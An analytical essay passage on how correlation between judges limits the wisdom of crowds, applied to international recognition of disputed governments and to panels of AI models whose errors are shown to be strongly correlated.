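If the correlation between judges is r, the effective number of independent judges can't exceed 1/r, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.3, the judgments of the 60 or so states that recognized Juan Guaidó would have carried almost as much information as those of the whole UN membership, but only a little more than those of a panel of nine.

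The formula is only an approximation because it describes how much an average varies, not how often a majority is right. Two hypothetical cases show how much these can differ. In both, 193 judges are each right 60 percent of the time and r is 0.125, so by the formula they are equivalent to 7.7 independent judges.

In the first world, the evidence is sound in three disputes out of four, and each judge is right 70 percent of the time in those. In the fourth, the evidence is misleading, and each judge is right only 30 percent of the time. The majority is right in nearly all the disputes with sound evidence and wrong in nearly all the others, so it is right about 75 percent of the time overall. In the second world, all the judges copy a single leader in one dispute out of eight and decide independently in the rest, and the majority is right about 95 percent of the time. Misleading evidence therefore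 lowers the majority's accuracy much more than occasional imitation does, even though the formula does not distinguish between them.

Some correlation therefore doesn't make a group useless. Krishna Ladha showed in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) that a majority can still do better than a single voter if the average correlation is low enough. But correlation does undermine Condorcet's promise of near-certainty. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, proved a more cautious theorem in 2013. They assume that judges are independent only once the shared facts of a case are fixed, and that those facts help the judges more often than they mislead them. Larger groups still do better, but only up to a ceiling, which is the chance that the facts point the right way plus half the chance that they point neither way. In the first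 of the two invented worlds, the ceiling is 75 percent.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's reasoning applies well to a disputed election. If the electoral commission's figures are false and nobody outside the country has any other figures, the hundredth foreign ministry to study them adds almost nothing. In Côte d'Ivoire, Choi Young-jin's separate tally was more useful than dozens more opinions about the official results because it was new evidence.

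### What moves foreign ministries

Nobody has measured r for the recognition of governments. Political scientists have mostly studied the recognition of new states, and Adhikari and Hodge argue in *Advancing “Government Recognition in Uncontested States” as a Research Agenda* that the recognition of rival governments should be studied separately. The numbers on new states are still useful as indirect evidence, because the same ministries make both kinds of decision.

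In *Friends in High Places*, Coggins (2011) used data on secessionist movements and great power recognition from 1931 to 2000 to argue that leaders admit new states when it serves their own interests, rather than just following events inside the country. Her later summary, *How Do States Respond to Secession?* (Coggins, 2017), describes the great powers as focal points around which other countries coordinate. The powers' position is decisive when they agree, and politics on the ground settles the matter only when they disagree.

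The great powers also seem to follow each other. *Continuous Recognition* (Huddleston 2018) reproduces estimates from Coggins's 2014 book, in which a great power was about 28 times as likely to recognize a new state at any given moment if another great power had already done so. Winning the war of independence raised the likelihood about fivefold. The likelihood fell to a fifth if both the great power and the country losing territory were autocracies.

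Some of the ratio of 28 must come from common causes rather than imitation. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, every great power had the same reason to recognize the new republics in the same few weeks, and would have done so without looking at the others. The evidence for imitation also depends on how recognition is measured. Huddleston combined formal recognition with aid, sanctions, UN votes and arms transfers into a continuous score of support for each separatist movement. On that score, the effect of another power's earlier recognition was tiny and not statistically significant, though he still concludes that states move toward recognition when other powers take positions. Governments may wait for others before announcing formal recognition, but give less visible kinds of support on their own.

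More than 100 countries have recognized Kosovo since it declared independence from Serbia in 2008, but the great powers were still divided over it more than ten years later. Siroky, Popovic and Mirilovic (2021), in *Unilateral secession, international recognition, and great power contestation*, found that military ties to the United States influenced which other countries recognized it. If so, many of those countries repeated a judgment the United States had made.

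Embassies follow a similar pattern. *Dependent Diplomacy* (Kinne 2014) found that states tend to open missions where their diplomatic partners already have them, and where many other countries do. These influences were among the strongest and most consistent predictors of where a state sent its diplomats. Kinne explains this partly by noting that a government with few diplomats and little knowledge of a distant country can learn from where others have gone.

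When two men claim a presidency, most of the world's foreign ministries have no ambassador in the capital to ask. Leiby and Butler report in *The Determinants of Diplomatic Dyads* that only about 21 percent of the 36,290 possible pairings of a sending and a receiving country had diplomatic ties in 2000, or about 40 countries for the average state. A small state that copies a better-informed neighbor may well reach a more accurate verdict, but that verdict adds no new information to the count of recognitions.

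Sharing intelligence has the same drawback. In February 2003 Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim rested mainly on one Iraqi defector whom German intelligence had interviewed. He later admitted to lying. An ally briefed by both the United States and Germany might have thought it had two sources.

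Regional blocs can coordinate more openly. Britain, France, Germany and Spain all recognized Guaidó on 4 February 2019, after giving Nicolás Maduro the same eight days to call an election.

Aid and trade raise a different problem, because a government that sells its recognition for them isn't judging the rival claims. The best-documented case is the contest between Beijing and Taipei, which began as a dispute over who governed China. The number of countries recognizing Taipei fell from 29 to 14 between 2000 and 2022, according to Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, which points to China's economic appeal and its use of coercion. Global Taiwan Institute's *Why Countries Abandon Taiwan* (2024) finds that a country usually switches after seeing its neighbors switch and receive Chinese aid. Panama, El Salvador, Nicaragua and Honduras switched in that order, and each of the last three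 had seen what the country before it received.

The institute's cases are all countries that switched recognition, which makes the pattern look more regular than it is. Guatemala borders two of them and still recognized Taipei in 2024. But *The Diplomacy of State Derecognition* reaches a similar conclusion after looking at Taiwan, Western Sahara and Kosovo. Governments that withdrew recognition in those cases were rarely responding to a change in the legal facts, and economic leverage and geopolitics explained more of their decisions.

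In Condorcet's terms, a vote for sale has a probability p of about one-half of being correct, because it doesn't depend on who is right. If the worse claimant has more money, p is lower.

The main opposing evidence, which does concern governments, is Landau-Wells's finding that states usually recognize whoever holds the capital. They seldom put their own gain first, and most of the exceptions were American refusals to recognize communist governments during the Cold War. This finding is reassuring about states' motives but not their independence, because states that apply the same rule to the same fact will reach the same answer.

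Italy recognized the Libyan rebels' National Transitional Council on 4 April 2011, when Muammar Qaddafi still held Tripoli, and France and the United States followed within about three months. Landau-Wells cites evidence that the Italian and French governments were partly seeking good treatment for their oil companies. Most states waited. Thirty recognized the council between 20 and 31 August, as the rebels took Tripoli. Russia did so on 1 September and China on 12 September, although both had objected to NATO's part in the war. The thirty governments that recognized the council in late August had very different interests, but their recognitions are evidence of little more than the fall of Tripoli.

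This evidence suggests that 193 governments amount to far fewer than 193 independent judges. The effective number may be between three and ten, but this is a guess. It would also vary by dispute, because states had more varied sources and interests in some contests than in others. An obscure coup in a country that few states follow might produce only two or three independent judgments.

### Panels of AI models

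Replacing the governments with several AI systems would remove some of these influences, because a model has no ambassador to place or aid to lose. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text and make many of the same mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with the formula above. Nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and DeepSeek's, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered the same question for every pair, and the most common human answer counted as correct.

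The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. If the models had erred independently, their majority vote should have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model was more accurate than the panel, scoring 84.2 percent to the panel's 77.7 percent on one and 91.2 percent to 88.7 percent on the other.

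All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Unanimity was therefore weak evidence that an answer was right. When all nine agreed, the answer was right about 91 percent of the time. Kohli calculates that this would have been 99.99 percent if the models had been independent.

Enlarging the panel from five models to nine raised the number of independent judges it was equivalent to from 1.96 to only 2.18. At that correlation, no number of models could be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges. Giving more weight to the more accurate models, or estimating each model's typical errors, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The human annotators were far less alike, and were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent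 judges on the three sets of questions.

These numbers may not apply directly to recognition, because newer models have overtaken the nine that Kohli tested and judging sentences is very different from judging elections. The answer key was also set by annotators' votes, and people disagreed on many of the items. If the models shared a defensible reading that most annotators rejected, the test would count it as nine correlated errors.

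In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency on multiple-choice questions with fixed answers. They compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. But a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 percent of the cases where both erred, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A council that chose models from different companies could have counted these two as separate judges.

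More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that accounts for two good models often agreeing because both are right. They also found that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves.

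Better models still make fewer mistakes, so a panel of them could be very reliable even if its members' errors were highly correlated. If each model was right 98 percent of the time, few people would care that the panel was worth only two independent judges. But the panel couldn't catch the remaining mistakes, because its members would agree on them. A claimant whose forged document fooled one model would have a good chance of fooling the rest. Recognition disputes also have no known correct answer to check the models against, so nobody could be sure that the 98 percent still applied.

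### Many governments, a few models

Suppose states keep the power to recognize governments, but their foreign ministries ask AI models to read the tally sheets, translate the court rulings and draft the advice. Formally, there would still be 193 judges. Any account of how ministries would behave is an inference, but simple arithmetic shows that even a little reliance would matter.

Suppose each government adopts its model's verdict half the time and reaches its own independent verdict otherwise. If all 193 use the same model, any two both follow it in a quarter of disputes, which makes r 0.25 and the effective number 3.9. If they divide evenly among three models whose errors correlate as strongly as Kohli's did, the effective number is about 6.6. Even if every government had its own model, with the same correlation between models, the 193 governments would be equivalent to fewer than ten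 independent judges. This generously assumes no other source of correlation.

Kim and colleagues simulated something similar in hiring. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then imagined firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from the set, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75 percent would have got none.

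Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every shared rejection was a mistake. But the same pattern would remove much of what makes recognition by many states tolerable for a claimant. When Washington rejected Maduro, he could turn to Moscow. A claimant whose documents were misinterpreted by the popular models might be rejected by governments that had never discussed him with each other, and their rejections would look like a worldwide consensus.

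Verdicts might still vary somewhat if ministries asked in different languages, since models have given different answers about disputed territory depending on the language used. That variation would not make any of the verdicts better informed.

Consulting models could still improve the outcome. In the hypothetical case where misleading evidence limited the majority of 193 states to being right 75 percent of the time, a single model that was right 80 percent of the time would do better. It might notice inconsistencies in thousands of tally sheets that no embassy has the staff to read. How much independence the states would lose by relying on it depends on how much they had, and the evidence on aid and imitation suggests they didn't have much. They would, however, lose the differences in language, contacts and interests that would let somebody notice when the model was wrong.

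Some of that loss is avoidable. Ministries could write down their own view before seeing the model's, and a quorum could collect sealed votes so that states didn't wait to see what the great powers did. These measures would prevent copying, though they wouldn't remove common causes. The founders of an enforcer could also choose AI judges by testing them on past disputes for shared mistakes, instead of counting how many companies made them. Sometimes the best addition to the panel would be a weaker model that made different mistakes, or a team of human investigators with access to the polling stations. Since another judge reading the same evidence adds so little, the money for a tenth judge might be better spent on a second, separately gathered set of evidence.

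### If there is no right answer

The analysis so far assumes that one claimant really is the government and that judges can be right or wrong about which one. Critics of jury theorems often doubt this for political questions. If questions of legitimacy have no correct answer, then neither p, the probability that a judge is right, nor correlated error has any meaning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the correct answer in these theorems can be a standard that a society has constructed for itself rather than a timeless moral truth. The standard only has to exist before the vote and not depend on how the vote is run. Effective control and a constitution can both meet this condition. On Pavlopoulos's account, outsiders are trying to find out whom a country has already chosen.

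On the constitutive view of recognition, the condition fails because the vote creates the fact that voters were supposed to discover. An enforcer's verdict on who has effective control would have the same defect. Such a vote can be fair or unfair, but adding voters doesn't make it more accurate.

Often, nobody has settled which question recognizing states should answer. One state may be asking who commands the army, another who won the election, and a third who is most likely to allow the next election, which was roughly the American reason for recognizing Delcy Rodríguez. Because these states are answering different questions, their decisions can't correct one another's mistakes. Some governments avoid answering at all. Adhikari and Hodge describe how foreign states have dealt with all sides in Myanmar since the coup without explicitly recognizing any of them, while people inside the country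 interpret the same diplomatic gestures in conflicting ways.

Sometimes a question has an answer, but nobody can determine it from the evidence that remains. In South Carolina in 1876, intimidation kept an unknown number of voters at home, and no recount could have shown how they would have voted.

A council could get more from its judges by asking them narrower questions, such as whether a tally sheet is forged, whether a president signed his resignation under threat, or which side's police patrol a given city. These questions have answers, and independent judges can correct each other on them. Deciding how much weight to give each answer is a different kind of task. In Honduras in 2009, for example, states could agree on what had happened to Manuel Zelaya, but the text of the constitution left it unclear whether removing him was unlawful.

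On that second kind of task, many judges are still useful, but for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A claimant has to bribe or deceive more of them, and the people who will live under the decision are more likely to have a judge who shares their interests. Separate judges offer this protection because no single patron controls them. A panel of nine models run by one company would offer little of it, even if their errors were uncorrelated.

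Correlation is also less of a reason to discount the judges' agreement when they are expressing values. Fifty democracies might all refuse to recognize a general who had cancelled an election. If they were judging whether a ballot was forged, their agreement might be worth only three independent opinions, and a careful investigator would discount it. But if they refuse because their citizens object to military rule, discounting their agreement would mean ignoring some citizens' objections because other citizens share them.
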